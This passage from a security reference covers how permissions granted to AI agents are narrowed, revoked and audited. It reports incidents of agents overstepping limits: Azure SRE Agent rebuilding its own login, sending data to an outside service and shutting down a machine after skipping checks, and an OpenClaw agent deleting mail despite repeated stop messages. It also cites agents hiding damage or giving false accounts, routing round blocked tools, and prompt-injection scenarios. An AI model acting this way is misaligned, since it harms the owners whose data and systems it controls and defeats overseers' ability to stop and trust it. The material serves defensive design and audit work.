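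Repeated attempts can also make a prompt injection attack more likely to succeed. Anthropic reports that in one benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5% to 6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses.

### An operator's case: Azure SRE Agent

Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in organisations' cloud systems. In August 2026, after a year in production, Microsoft described four failures, none of which involved an attacker:

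- When its GitHub token expired during an early test, the agent read its own program's source code and rebuilt the login procedure. It persuaded a researcher to complete the login, then saved the new tokens for later use.
- Asked to interpret a screenshot without a tool for reading images, it uploaded the test image to a free text-recognition service on the public internet.
- It found a customer's credential in a code repository, quoted it in a report and saved it to memory with a note never to use it.
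- It was supposed to make five safety checks before shutting down virtual machines. When the logging service failed after the third, it recalled a similar case and shut a machine down anyway.

Before these failures, the agent's program, its credentials and the code it wrote all shared one machine. Microsoft observes that code in such a setup can read, change or stop the check meant to govern it. The company moved the agent's code and tools into a small virtual machine that can contact only approved destinations, and left the policy and credentials outside.

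Programs in the virtual machine now receive a placeholder instead of a real credential. A proxy outside the virtual machine exchanges the placeholder for the credential only if the request matches the current tool call, the approved destination and the approved operation. Each placeholder works once. If the agent needs to add code to one branch of a repository, it can't use the same placeholder to change that repository's settings or another repository. Each placeholder therefore permits much less than the GitHub token that Parkinson and colleagues describe.

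The placeholder does not help when a secret is part of the data the agent reads, as with the customer's credential. Microsoft is testing a filter for such cases that removes secrets from a tool's output before the model sees it. The filter applies least privilege to returned data, and telling the model later to forget the secret would be a poor substitute.

Better credentials also don't prevent a permitted action from being wrong. Microsoft describes a simple policy in which the agent reads freely, waits for approval before making changes, and can't delete anything. This policy treats restarting a test machine the same as restarting a critical database. The company is building a separate reviewer that considers the operation, its target and the evidence for it, so that low-risk changes can go ahead without human approval. It calls this the least settled part of the design.

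An operator still has to check how a particular installation works. Microsoft's documentation lists an Autonomous mode, a mode that asks for approval and a read-only mode. It also states that the agent can run any command available in Azure's command-line program. According to Microsoft's guide, when the agent lacks permission for a command, an administrator, but not an ordinary user, can temporarily lend it their own, and the result names the person who did so.

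Microsoft also found gaps in the new design, which it has since closed. When one tool blocked an action, the agent could carry it out through another channel, and an MCP server could expand what it offered after approval without anyone noticing. Microsoft gives no rates of wrong approvals or refusals, so its account is evidence of how such systems fail, but not of how well the new controls work.

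### Blocked attacks, wrong refusals and effort

A system can achieve a low attack success rate by stopping a lot of legitimate work. IsolateGPT, which separates an agent's tools and flags calls outside a plan, let through only 0.82% of the AgentDojo attacks in Ji and colleagues' tests. But it wrongly flagged 18.31% of ordinary tasks that used two tools, while SEAgent flagged none.

Even a low rate of wrong refusals can matter to someone who uses an agent every day. At SEAgent's rate of 5.13%, a person who gave an agent ten tasks a week that each used three or more tools would have one wrongly stopped about every two weeks. That may be tolerable if a refusal takes a minute to deal with. But when a rule calls for the user's decision, SEAgent can offer "Always allow this pattern", and an impatient user could turn one refusal into a permanent exception.

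Progent relies on a model to judge what the task requires, so its users have to accept the risk that the model gets it wrong. SEAgent depends on somebody labeling every tool in advance. A laptop owner would probably use labels from the makers of the agent and its tools, who wouldn't know that the owner's home folder contains a cloud credential file.

Even with better rules, narrowing also cannot stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task requires, and Shi and colleagues explicitly exclude these attacks. A forged receipt for $80 could pass every check in this section, because the owner asked the assistant to read receipts and enter their amounts.

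## What does revoking a permission stop, and what continues?

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, could not stop her OpenClaw agent from deleting her email. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete from an inbox, and had added "don't action until I tell you to". According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, this had worked well on a small test inbox. But her real inbox was so large that the agent program had to compress the conversation, which removed the instruction.

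Yue's screenshot shows four messages she sent between 6:00 and 6:03 pm. She first asked what the agent was doing, then wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, including one it labelled a "nuclear option" for everything older than 15 February not on a list of messages to keep. Yue ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and killed all the relevant processes, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*.

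Readers told Yue afterwards that OpenClaw had a built-in "stop" command, but none of her messages was just that word. The release notes in *npm openclaw 2026.2.24* list "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" as new phrases that stop a run, so her version had probably passed those phrases to the model as ordinary messages. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now also lists "stop don't do anything". By default, any other message sent during a run only guides the model at its next turn.

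The public account rests on Yue's own posts. At a conference in March, the researcher Kate Crawford said that the agent had deleted the entire inbox (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*). But the "nuclear option" command exempted recent messages and the keep list, and none of these accounts gives the number of messages lost.

Killing the processes stopped the deletions but did not revoke the agent's permission to use the mailbox. The agent had reached the mailbox through a command-line program for Gmail. Unless Yue also removed that program's access, a restarted agent could have used the mailbox again.

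### Five places to withdraw a permission

Revocation can take place in the agent's settings, on the computer or at a remote service, with different effects.

| What the owner withdraws | What stops at once | What stops later | What does not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool, in the settings | New calls to that tool, once the agent program has loaded the change | Calls in sessions that still use the old settings | The same action through another tool |
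| The running process | Its own work on the laptop | Processes it started, if something ends them | Requests a server has accepted, and scheduled jobs |
| A stored credential | New attempts to read the file | Use by programs that hold a copy in memory, when they exit | Use of other copies, because the credential itself remains valid |
| A remote service's token | Requests to services that ask the issuer about each token | Requests to services that check only the expiry time | Completed actions, and access through other keys |
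| Authority passed to sub-agents | Sub-agents that the stop command covers | Sub-agents with tokens of their own, when those expire | Jobs the sub-agents have already submitted |

In the example setup, deleting the cloud credential file would stop the assistant from reading it again. If the assistant had already copied the key, the copy would still work, because only the cloud provider can disable the key.

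### Stopping the agent and its helpers

A stop command has to reach everything the agent has started. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* explains that sending /stop in a chat cancels the current work, clears the queue and cancels the active sub-agents. The reply shows how many sub-agents stopped and how many did not. Commands the agent deliberately started in the background keep running, and the owner has to end them separately. Sub-agents also keep running when the agent that started them finishes or times out.

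OpenClaw's gateway also keeps running. The how-to site allthings.how recommends stopping it with a separate command, then probing it to check that it no longer responds.

In current versions of OpenClaw, killing every process, as Yue did, may stop sub-agents only temporarily, because the program can resume them after a restart. It does not resume work that the owner explicitly stopped. Before resuming other work, it checks that the person who authorised it still has access, so work authorised through the gateway's shared password does not resume if the owner has changed that password in the meantime.

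Developers who build their own agents depend on the stop functions in programming frameworks. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six frameworks: LangGraph in its Python and JavaScript versions, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The tests used no language model. Each was a tiny program whose actions wrote lines to a log, so the log showed whether an action took place during a pause, after a cancellation or twice. None of the six frameworks fully behaved as the names of its stop functions suggest:

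- **Approval.** Five frameworks can ask for approval before an action. In all five, the request paused its own branch of the work but not an action running in parallel.
- **Resuming.** In both versions of LangGraph, an action completed before the pause could run again when the work resumed.
- **Cancellation.** An action in a separate thread could take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled.
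- **Timeouts.** Some actions took effect after their deadline. One framework avoided the problem by refusing to put a timeout on an action that it could not cancel.

Suppose the assistant asks for permission to submit the expenses form and, in the same step, emails the accounts department. The owner reads the form and refuses, but the email has already gone.

When Khan ran live models in unmodified frameworks, actions got past the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs (17.9%). This happened whenever a model planned the two actions in parallel. In more natural episodes from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, the models made changes one at a time, so the gap had no effect. The framework makers never formally promised the stricter behaviour, and Khan leaves open whether each gap is a bug or a design choice.

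Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is a separate program that every action must pass through before it takes effect. It holds actions during a pause and rejects those that belong to a cancelled run. It blocked every violation Khan had measured and added about a millisecond to each change. But it controls only the actions that pass through it, so the shell in the example setup could bypass it unless a sandbox closed the other routes.

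Stopping an agent can also prevent its clean-up from running. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes an agent program that passed tests checking that, when stopped, it started no new tools, withdrew open approval prompts and stopped its sub-agents. But it then crashed on exit and skipped the hooks meant to run at the end of a session. If an owner relied on one of those hooks to delete a temporary credential, the credential would still be on disk.

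### OAuth tokens and the delay

Closing an agent does not sign it out of remote services. Many services give programs access through OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant limited access without sharing a password. The program receives an access token, which it sends with each request. This token typically expires within minutes or hours, but the program often also receives a longer-lasting refresh token, which it uses to get new access tokens. In the example setup, the calendar server would probably hold such tokens if the calendar is online. The webmail session uses a cookie instead, and the owner ends it by signing out of that session at the webmail service.

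The internet standard RFC 7009, *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), defines how a program asks the issuer to cancel a token. Issuers that follow it must be able to cancel refresh tokens and should be able to cancel access tokens. An issuer that can cancel both should respond to the cancellation of a refresh token by also cancelling the access tokens from the same grant. Cancelling only an access token may not end the agent's access, because the issuer may leave the refresh token valid and the agent can use it to obtain another access token. The issuer also reports success for a token it does not recognise, so a successful reply does not prove that the right token has stopped working.

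Even a correct revocation can take effect late, because the service that accepts a token is often separate from the server that issued it. Some services ask the issuer about each token. Others check only the token's signature and expiry time, which requires no contact with the issuer, so they never learn of the revocation. If a token has a lifetime of L minutes and the owner revokes it t minutes after issue, such a service will accept it for another

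L − t minutes.

If a service accepts a token until it expires, a 60-minute token revoked at minute 10 works for 50 more minutes, long enough for 3,000 requests at one per second. A 5-minute token can work for at most 5 minutes after revocation, provided the issuer refuses to renew it. If the owner is equally likely to revoke at any point in a token's life, the average delay is half the lifetime, or 30 minutes for the 60-minute token and 2.5 minutes for the 5-minute token.

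With shorter token lifetimes, an agent requests tokens more often and depends more on the issuer. To hold a valid token for eight hours, it needs eight 60-minute tokens or 96 five-minute ones. If the issuer fails for more than five minutes, an agent using five-minute tokens will be interrupted, whereas a 60-minute token might outlast the failure. The agent also needs a longer-lived credential, usually a refresh token, to keep obtaining new tokens, and the owner has to revoke that too.

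Services can avoid most of the delay before a revocation takes effect by checking every token with the issuer. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, consider revocation extremely hard or even impossible when services validate tokens entirely offline. An online check slows each transaction by adding a network request, but they think this is worthwhile in most cases.

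### Permissions passed to other agents

An agent can use one token to obtain another, perhaps one that lets a sub-agent read a single calendar. RFC 8693, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), describes how a program presents the first token to the issuer and receives the second. The new token can name both the owner and the sub-agent acting for the owner.

According to the standard, the exchange does not tightly link the two tokens, and whether revoking the first also revokes the second depends on the system. Suppose the assistant exchanges its token at minute 9, and the sub-agent's new token has its own 60-minute lifetime. If the owner revokes the assistant's token at minute 10, the sub-agent's could still work until minute 69. An issuer can shorten this delay by never letting an exchanged token outlast the original. Removing the delay requires a record of which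 tokens came from which, and services that check tokens with the issuer.

Subramanian and Sengupta propose tokens that carry the whole chain of grants. In their example, a user planning a trip to Paris authorises a coordinating agent, which authorises other agents to reserve flights and hotels. If the user revokes the coordinator's token, any service that checks the chain online will refuse the other agents too. But a seat an agent has already reserved stays reserved until somebody releases it or the reservation lapses.

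Revoking a grant along with every permission passed on from it can remove too much, because an agent may have received the same permission from someone else. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that schedules a data export shortly before its organisation revokes its manager's permission. The export must not run if the agent's permission came only through the manager, but it may run if the organisation had also authorised the agent directly. Before the revocation, a list of who can do what would be identical in both cases.

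Choi and colleagues prove that such a list can hide a huge number of differences. Imagine that an organisation authorises the first of N agents, the first authorises the second, and so on down a chain. A further grant that skips one or more links changes nobody's current access. There are N(N − 1)/2 possible grants of this kind, so one list of current permissions is compatible with

2^(N(N − 1)/2)

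different histories, and for any two of them some later series of revocations gives different results. With ten agents, there are 2^45 histories, or about 35 trillion. Yet a program needs only 45 bits to tell them apart, one for each possible extra grant. A system that supports revocation should therefore record who granted each permission as well as who holds it.

Language models are bad at tracking what a revocation stops and what continues. Choi and colleagues built pairs of cases with the same current permissions and the same later revocation but opposite correct answers. Given short extracts of the history, four open models got both answers right in at most two of 16 pairs. When the researchers added a trusted, up-to-date "allow" or "deny", the models got 15 or 16 pairs right, which mainly shows that they could repeat a correct decision. Models also gave wrong answers when the records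 contained enough information, so ordinary software should look up the permission and enforce the result.

Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that works directly on the record of grants. When VERA revokes a single link between agents, it preserves access to a shared agent only while an independent chain of grants still supports that access.

### Work already on its way

A task may still have an effect after its owner cancels it, revokes its token and sees its process exit. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that puts a message in a remote queue and makes a reservation with a provider. Its controller then completes all three steps, but the queue has already accepted the message, and another worker can use it to turn the reservation into a final transaction.

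Zhu and Wang define a stricter goal, root-scoped quiescence. A root is an original source of authority, such as the owner's approval of a task. The system is quiescent for that root when no further action can take effect on its authority and it has accounted for the actions already accepted. Their protocol has four main steps:

1. A central record retires the current version of the root, after which nobody can issue new permissions under it.
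2. Each service installs a fence, a check at the point where an action takes effect, which rejects actions that rely on the retired version.
3. Each service reports the work it accepted before its fence and the messages it exchanged with other services.
4. A coordinator compares the reports and declares the root quiescent only if they are complete and account for every message.

Work that another root independently supports can continue once the system has recorded the change of support. If a service doesn't report, the result is "indeterminate", and waiting longer doesn't make it a success.

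Zhu and Wang tested the protocol in 17 simulated runs without real service providers, and every outcome matched their predictions. Two runs that only cancelled the task and one that only retired the root still accepted an action scheduled earlier. Two runs that also had a fence rejected the action, as did one with a restart and one with a leftover process. A separately written checker accepted the records of all 17 runs and rejected 44 altered versions.

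These results support the protocol's logic but don't show that it is practical, because it needs every service involved to cooperate. Ordinary webmail services and expenses sites don't give their users such a fence, so the result for the example setup would usually be indeterminate, and the owner would have to check each service for late effects.

### Permissions that end with a subtask

The owner has less to revoke if permissions end on their own. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents Portico, a program that gives a coding agent temporary access for one part of a task. In one example, the agent has to pass a timeout setting from one source file to another. It starts with access to the first file and its test. When it requests access to the second file, Portico checks the request against rules written for the task and issues one handle for reading and another for writing.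 Once the tests pass, Portico removes the handles from the tools the model can see and rejects attempts to reuse them.

Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a system that issued the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed the tasks equally well. After the relevant part of each task had ended, Portico rejected all ten attempts to reuse an old permission, and the other system allowed all ten. In a separate test of six outdated writes, none went through with Portico, and all six did without revocation. These small tests establish that the mechanism works, but they don't measure how often agents reuse old permissions in practice.

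Someone has to write Portico's rules, and Portico controls only actions that pass through it. A file's contents also stay in the conversation after access ends. Still, a similar rule would suit the expenses task. The assistant could lose access to webmail after collecting the receipts and before opening the expenses form.

### Lasting effects and undoing file changes

Some of what an agent does no longer depends on the permission it used:

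- **Submitted requests.** The expenses site keeps a submitted form, and a recipient keeps an email.
- **Copied data.** Text that the assistant read remains in the conversation, and possibly in logs and on other people's computers.
- **Scheduled jobs and startup files.** The operating system can run a command every night, or at every login, without the agent.
- **New keys.** If the cloud credential allows it, the assistant can create a second key, which may work after the owner disables the first.
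- **Saved instructions.** After the deletions, Yue's agent wrote her rule about asking first into a memory file that it would load in later sessions. A stranger's instruction saved in the same way would last just as long.

Credentials that outsiders have copied can keep working after the owner deletes the originals. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, warned that outsiders could read every credential an OpenClaw agent used if its owner had exposed a misconfigured control page to the internet (Krebs on Security, 2026). A cursory search found hundreds of exposed servers. Their owners would have to cancel each credential with the service that issued it.

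File changes can be easier to reverse if an earlier version exists. For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Where the outcome was known, 31% of the harms were easy to reverse, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% caused a permanent loss of some or all of the data. These percentages probably overstate how severe ordinary mistakes are, because people are more likely to report serious losses. In 28 reports, the agent had lost an instruction during a long session, as in Yue's case.

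The agent can't be relied on to identify what needs undoing. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in another 11% it gave a false account of events.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux file system that records changes in a staging area and leaves the original files untouched until the user accepts the changes. It also saves snapshots, so the agent can see what a command altered and return to an earlier state. Users can adjust the file access rules while the agent works.

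Agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks that had a hidden destructive side effect. In the other three, the change looked to the agent like part of the job, but the user could still reject it at the end. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time with or without YoloFS, and they interrupted the user less often with it.

Staging could also hold back a change to a startup file or a memory file, if YoloFS covers the file's folder. The user would still have to recognise the bad change among the good ones. YoloFS cannot undo a disclosure, because whoever has read a leaked password still knows it.

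### A revocation procedure for the example setup

Suppose the owner finds that the assistant has been following instructions from a fake invoice. The procedure below deals first with the running agent, then with the online accounts, and finally with the laptop again. The owner should use a phone or another computer for steps 2 to 4.

| Step | Action | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent | Send the exact stop command, end all the agent's processes, and disconnect the laptop from the network | The list of running processes shows no agent, background command or calendar server |
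| 2. Webmail | Sign out all sessions, change the password, and remove unfamiliar connected apps, forwarding rules and scheduled messages | The account lists only devices, apps and rules that the owner recognises |
| 3. Cloud account | Disable the key from the credential file, then any keys, users or jobs created since the task began | The provider shows the old key as disabled and lists no unfamiliar ones |
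| 4. Calendar | Remove the calendar server's access at the calendar service | The server no longer appears among the connected apps |
| 5. Laptop | Copy the logs for later study, then remove unfamiliar hooks, skills, MCP servers, scheduled jobs, startup commands and memory entries | After a restart without a network connection, no unexpected process appears |
| 6. Old credentials | Reconnect the laptop and try each old session, key and token on something harmless | Every attempt fails, both at once and after the longest token lifetime has passed |
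| 7. Consequences | Withdraw the form, warn the recipients of unwanted emails, and restore damaged files from a backup | The expenses site shows the form as withdrawn, and the receipts match the backup |
| 8. New permissions | Grant only what the next task needs | Harmless boundary tests fail on every forbidden route |

The owner should send the stop command before killing the agent because some programs resume work that a kill interrupted. If the agent does not respond within a few seconds, the owner should kill it anyway. Disconnecting the laptop from the network cuts the agent off from a remote model, so it cannot choose new actions, but a script that is already running can still delete local files.

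The owner secures webmail before the other accounts because whoever controls the mailbox may be able to reset the passwords for those accounts. In the cloud account, the owner disables the old key before looking for new ones, since otherwise someone could use the old key to create another after the search.

Step 6 needs two rounds because a token can keep working for a while after the owner revokes the permission. If the calendar service checks only expiry times and its tokens last 60 minutes, an old token may still work immediately after step 4 but should fail an hour later. A token that still works then probably comes from a grant the owner missed. The owner should check the service's list of connected apps again and, if nothing there explains it, ask the service to cancel all tokens for the account.

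The owner cannot confirm that a stranger has deleted a document the assistant sent out. The owner can use the logs and the sent folder to work out what left the laptop, and should replace every password or key in anything that was sent.

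## What would an audit of granted permissions need to show?

After the fake invoice misled the assistant, the owner had to search for keys, connected apps and forwarding rules during the emergency. An earlier audit could have listed most of them and how to revoke each one.

Surapani and colleagues want a system to check, at every tool call, whose authority the agent is using, for what task, through which chain of delegation, on which service, within what limits and with what evidence. An audit also has to cover calls that the agent has not made yet, so it needs to show more, such as what the permissions allow in combination and what would remain after a permission is revoked.

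### Twelve items and their evidence

The list in this table is this reference's own synthesis, based on the failures described in earlier sections. No standard prescribes it.

| Item | Why it matters | Acceptable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Whose authority the agent uses | Other people may take the agent's actions for the owner's | The account behind each process, browser session and token |
| Each resource and right | A word like "browser" doesn't reveal that the agent can delete mail | A folder's access list, the rights a service shows for a token, or a harmless trial |
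| Where the grant came from | The owner has to withdraw it there | A line in a settings file, or a service's list of connected apps |
| What enforces the limit | A model can ignore an instruction, but not a kernel rule | The mechanism, its version and proof that it is running |
| Whether the agent can change the grant or its limit | The agent could remove a limit that it can edit | A harmless edit attempted by every route |
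| What the combinations make possible | A list of single permissions omits the paths between them | A list of paths, each tested or marked as inferred |
| What is unused or unnecessary | The owner can usually remove it at little cost | Logs for a stated period, compared with what the task needs |
| Which boundary tests passed | A setting may not work as its label suggests | The date, route, software version and resulting error message |
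| What is logged, and who can alter the log | A gap in the log looks like inactivity | A harmless action found in the log, and a failed attempt to edit the entry |
| When each grant expires | A forgotten grant may otherwise last for years | The expiry time that the issuer shows |
| How to revoke it, and what survives | Closing the agent leaves keys, jobs and copies behind | A trial revocation, then a failed attempt to use the old access |
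| What remains unknown | A blank entry could mean "safe" or "not checked" | A list of open questions, with a way to answer each one |

An audit should first show whose authority the agent acts under, because that affects how far anyone can trust the records. *Back to the Future*, by two engineers at NIST, the US standards agency, warns against running a local agent under the user's own account. The agent can then impersonate the user, and nobody can prove afterwards which of them acted. The paper recommends giving agents their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the person who operates them. Anthropic considers it an open question whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit the user's, and expects the answer to be a blend of the two. In the example setup, the webmail service records the assistant's actions as the owner's, so an audit should warn that these records can't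 show which of them sent a message.

The entry on enforcement should also state when the check happens. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate and five other security agencies, 2026) gives the example of a customer support agent whose permissions the organisation checks only at startup. After an attacker compromises a scheduling component, the agent still relies on the results of that check when it calls functions that manage customers' accounts. An audit that recorded only that access control was on would have missed this weakness.

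In another of the agencies' examples, an agent that installs software updates can write to any file. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. Its permissions let it alter evidence that an investigator would need, though the organisation may have thought of it only as an installer.

### The completed report

The report below describes the example setup with the shell sandbox from the earlier boundary tests, and it reuses the invented results of those tests. The sandbox also lets the shell write only to the downloads and receipts folders. The calendar is online.

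| Item | Shell | File tool | Browser | Calendar server | Cloud credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Owner's account, inside a sandbox | Owner's account | Owner's webmail session | Owner's account and a calendar token | Owner's cloud account |
| Rights | Read most files, write to two folders, contact two sites | Read and write the whole home folder | Read, send and delete mail; open any site | Declared: calendar events. Effective: whatever the owner's account can do | Unknown |
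| Source | Agent settings | Agent settings | Owner's sign-in | Agent settings and the calendar service | A cloud program the owner once used |
| Enforcement | Operating system | Agent program's rules | Webmail service | Only the limits of the owner's account | Cloud provider |
| Can the agent change it? | Only if the owner approves an exception | Yes, after a prompt | It can add forwarding rules and connected apps | The server's process can | Perhaps, by creating another key |
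| Unused or unnecessary | Network access | Everything outside two folders | Sending and deleting mail | Everything except trip dates | All of it |
| Boundary tests | All three blocked | Dummy file opened; settings change led to a prompt | Test domain reached | All three succeeded | None |
| Log | Commands, but not every file they open | Each call | Clicks and pages, but not always what the agent read | Tool calls, but not the process's other activity | Only the provider's own log |
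| Expiry | None | None | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Revocation | End the process and remove the tool | Remove or narrow the rule | Sign out at the webmail service | End the process and disconnect it at the calendar service | Disable the key at the provider |
| What survives | Background commands, changed files | Text in the conversation, changed files | Sent mail, forwarding rules, connected apps | Copied data, startup commands | New keys, running jobs |

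The cloud credential appears only because the owner searched the disk. NIST's engineers call such leftovers "orphaned credentials" and warn that an agent may find one while pursuing a goal and use it to gain further access. They also note that an ordinary access key does not identify its holder.

The remaining items belong to the setup as a whole.

| Combination | Possible result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
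| File tool and browser | A private file reaches a stranger's website | Tested: the dummy file's random string arrived at the test site |
| Shell and the permitted webmail site | A command sends a file to a stranger's account on the same service | Inferred |
| Webmail and browser | The assistant resets passwords and enters other accounts | Inferred from the reset options of two shops |
| Calendar server and agent settings | A new hook runs outside the sandbox at the start of every session | Inferred: the test server could edit the settings |
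| Calendar server and cloud credential | The server's process uses the cloud account | Inferred |

The shell appears in this table even though it passed all its boundary tests, because those tests did not cover misuse of permitted sites. The two calendar entries apply only if the server contains hostile code. The owner has read the current code and found none, but the settings don't pin the server to that version.

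Four questions remain open. The owner can answer the first three by looking at online accounts:

- What does the cloud key permit?
- Which other accounts accept a password reset by email alone?
- When does the webmail session end?
- Does the calendar server contact anything besides the calendar service? The owner could find out by recording its network connections for a week.

### A one-page version for the owner

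The full report is useful for checking and revoking permissions, but it is organised by tool, while the owner makes decisions about consequences. A tool can have several consequences, some of which other tools can also cause. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an assistant that booked gym classes in Australia further ahead than the rules allowed. It also took another customer off a waiting list without its user's approval, and could not reverse this. A list of tools might have described this access only as "browser: gym website".

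The one-page version therefore puts actions first and states whether the owner could undo them.

**Expenses assistant: what it can do on this laptop**

| Consequence | What it can do now | Can you undo it? | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send | Send email as you to anyone | No | Give it a separate browser profile and a second mailbox that receives only receipts |
| Spend | Possibly run up charges with an old cloud key, or order from shops after resetting your passwords | Sometimes | Disable the key if nothing else uses it; the second mailbox prevents the resets |
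| Delete | Delete your mail and any file in your home folder | Only from a backup | Limit the file tool to a receipts folder, and keep a backup |
| Disclose | Copy private files or messages to a website | No | Limit the browser to the new mailbox and the expenses site, turn off the shell's network access, and type in trip dates instead of running the calendar server |

**Do this first:** disable the cloud key. The expenses task doesn't need it.

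**Still possible afterwards:** the assistant could email your receipts to a stranger, or put wrong amounts in the form.

**Not known:** what the cloud key can do, and whether anyone has already copied it.

**Check again:** in three months, or when you add an extension, install an update or give the assistant a new kind of task.

This page leaves out the names of sandboxes and settings files, which the owner can find in the full report. It keeps the open questions because without them a short page could look like a complete assurance. Nobody has yet tested such a page on users.

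### An operator's report on many machines

A company with 400 laptops would need one report covering all of them, and it would have to start with a count of the agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a registry of trusted agents, comparing it periodically with the agents that are running, and denying access to any agent or key that isn't in it. The comparison can reveal agents that employees installed without approval, and entries for agents that nobody runs any more, whose keys may still work.

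The operator could then group the laptops by configuration, so that those with the same agent version, settings and extensions share one full report. A separate list of exceptions would cover individual differences, such as one employee's decision to allow every shell command. Administrator settings make large groups more likely.

Boundary tests on every machine may take too long, but a sample can miss rare failures. Suppose the sandbox fails on 18 of the 400 laptops. A random sample of 60 would miss all 18 about one time in 20. Failures tend to cluster, since laptops with the same outdated version share the same fault, so the sample should include every configuration.

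An audit needs separate entries for shared components. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks that access only when it installs the agent. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool the agent uses and gains the agent's access. The attacker can change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out the actions. A reviewer who looked at the tool alone would have rated it harmless, so an operator should rate each shared tool by the most powerful agent that relies on it.

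A separate list of permissions for each agent also omits what agents can do through one another. Wang and colleagues, who built AgentFlow, give the example of a research agent that can only search the web itself but can hand its work to a second agent that sends email. The two agents share a memory, and every email requires approval. A useful inventory would record the handover, the shared memory and the approval rule, because the research agent's own list of tools doesn't include email.

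In a company, one person may use an agent, another may set its permissions and a third may suffer the consequences. The agencies advise organisations to state in their policies who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns the risk. For each shared key, the audit report should also name someone who can revoke it, including at night, and list the teams that would then lose access. If an agent can read an employee's mailbox, the report should record that access without copying any of the mail.

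### What official documents ask for

NIST has no finished standard for agents' permissions yet. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST draft from February, consists mostly of questions. These include how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and who may see data that an agent has combined from several sources. The proposed project would first cover agents in companies and government agencies, and might later cover individuals' agents.

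The draft received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In November 2026, NCCoE's project web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the project as soliciting comments. (The page uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the draft had "AI".) *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (Technology Policy Institute, 2026) reports a consensus among responses to a separate NIST request about agent security that the agency's digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Companies such as Okta and Cloudflare asked for unique agent identities, narrow permissions and revocation at machine speed.

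NIST is also preparing control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI. Its *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) lists a planned volume on single agents and groups of agents, and gives 2027 as the expected completion year for the series.

The six agencies' May 2026 guidance is much more concrete. It advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data, and to use them only for low-risk tasks. The example setup would go against that advice.

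The table compares the twelve items with the guidance and with NIST's draft and blog post. These texts recommend controls and raise questions, but none is a template for an audit report. The judgements about what they cover were made for this reference.

| Item | NIST's draft and blog post | Six agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | An identity for each agent, linked to a person | An identity and keys for each agent |
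| Resources and rights | Narrow access | Exact resources, operations and periods |
| Source of the grant | Delegation by a known user | Recorded chains of grants |
| Enforcement | Policy checks and sandboxes | A central check of every request |
| Changes by the agent | **Omitted** | A ban on agents changing their own privileges |
| Combinations | A question about combined data | Analysis of the whole system, but **no list of harmful combinations** |
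| Unused permissions | Least privilege, but **no comparison with use** | Minimum access, but **no comparison with use** |
| Boundary tests | **Omitted** | Regular attempts to bypass safeguards |
| Logs | Tamper-proof records of actions | Logs that agents cannot write to |
| Expiry | Short-lived credentials | Temporary credentials and expiry timers |
| Revocation | Revocation of keys, but **not what survives** | Prompt revocation and rollback, but **not what survives** |
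| Unknowns | **Omitted** | General warnings, but **no list for each setup** |

The gap on combinations also exists in research. After reviewing 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues named limits on aggregation as one of two main unsolved problems in agent authorisation, along with enforcement while the agent is running. The agencies also observe that risks often come from interactions between components. They recommend safety-engineering methods that analyse a system as a whole, though these suit a hospital or a power company better than the owner of one laptop.

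Two other documents often come up in this context, but they aren't in the table because neither describes a particular machine. The *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, which the six agencies include among their resources, comes from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks. It can remind an auditor to look for a certain kind of path, but it can't establish whether that path exists on a particular laptop. ISO/IEC 42001, which Anthropic refers readers to for governance, is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. A company can have sound management processes while an old cloud key remains on one employee's disk. An auditor who uses either document still has to fill in all twelve items for the machine in question.

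### When to repeat the audit

An audit describes a setup on one day, so it won't include permissions added later. The procurement scenario shows how much can change when an organisation checks permissions only once. The audit report should therefore list the changes that would make parts of it out of date.

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| Update to the agent program, its model or the operating system | Enforcement and all boundary tests |
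| New or updated skill, hook or MCP server | Its process's rights and any new combinations |
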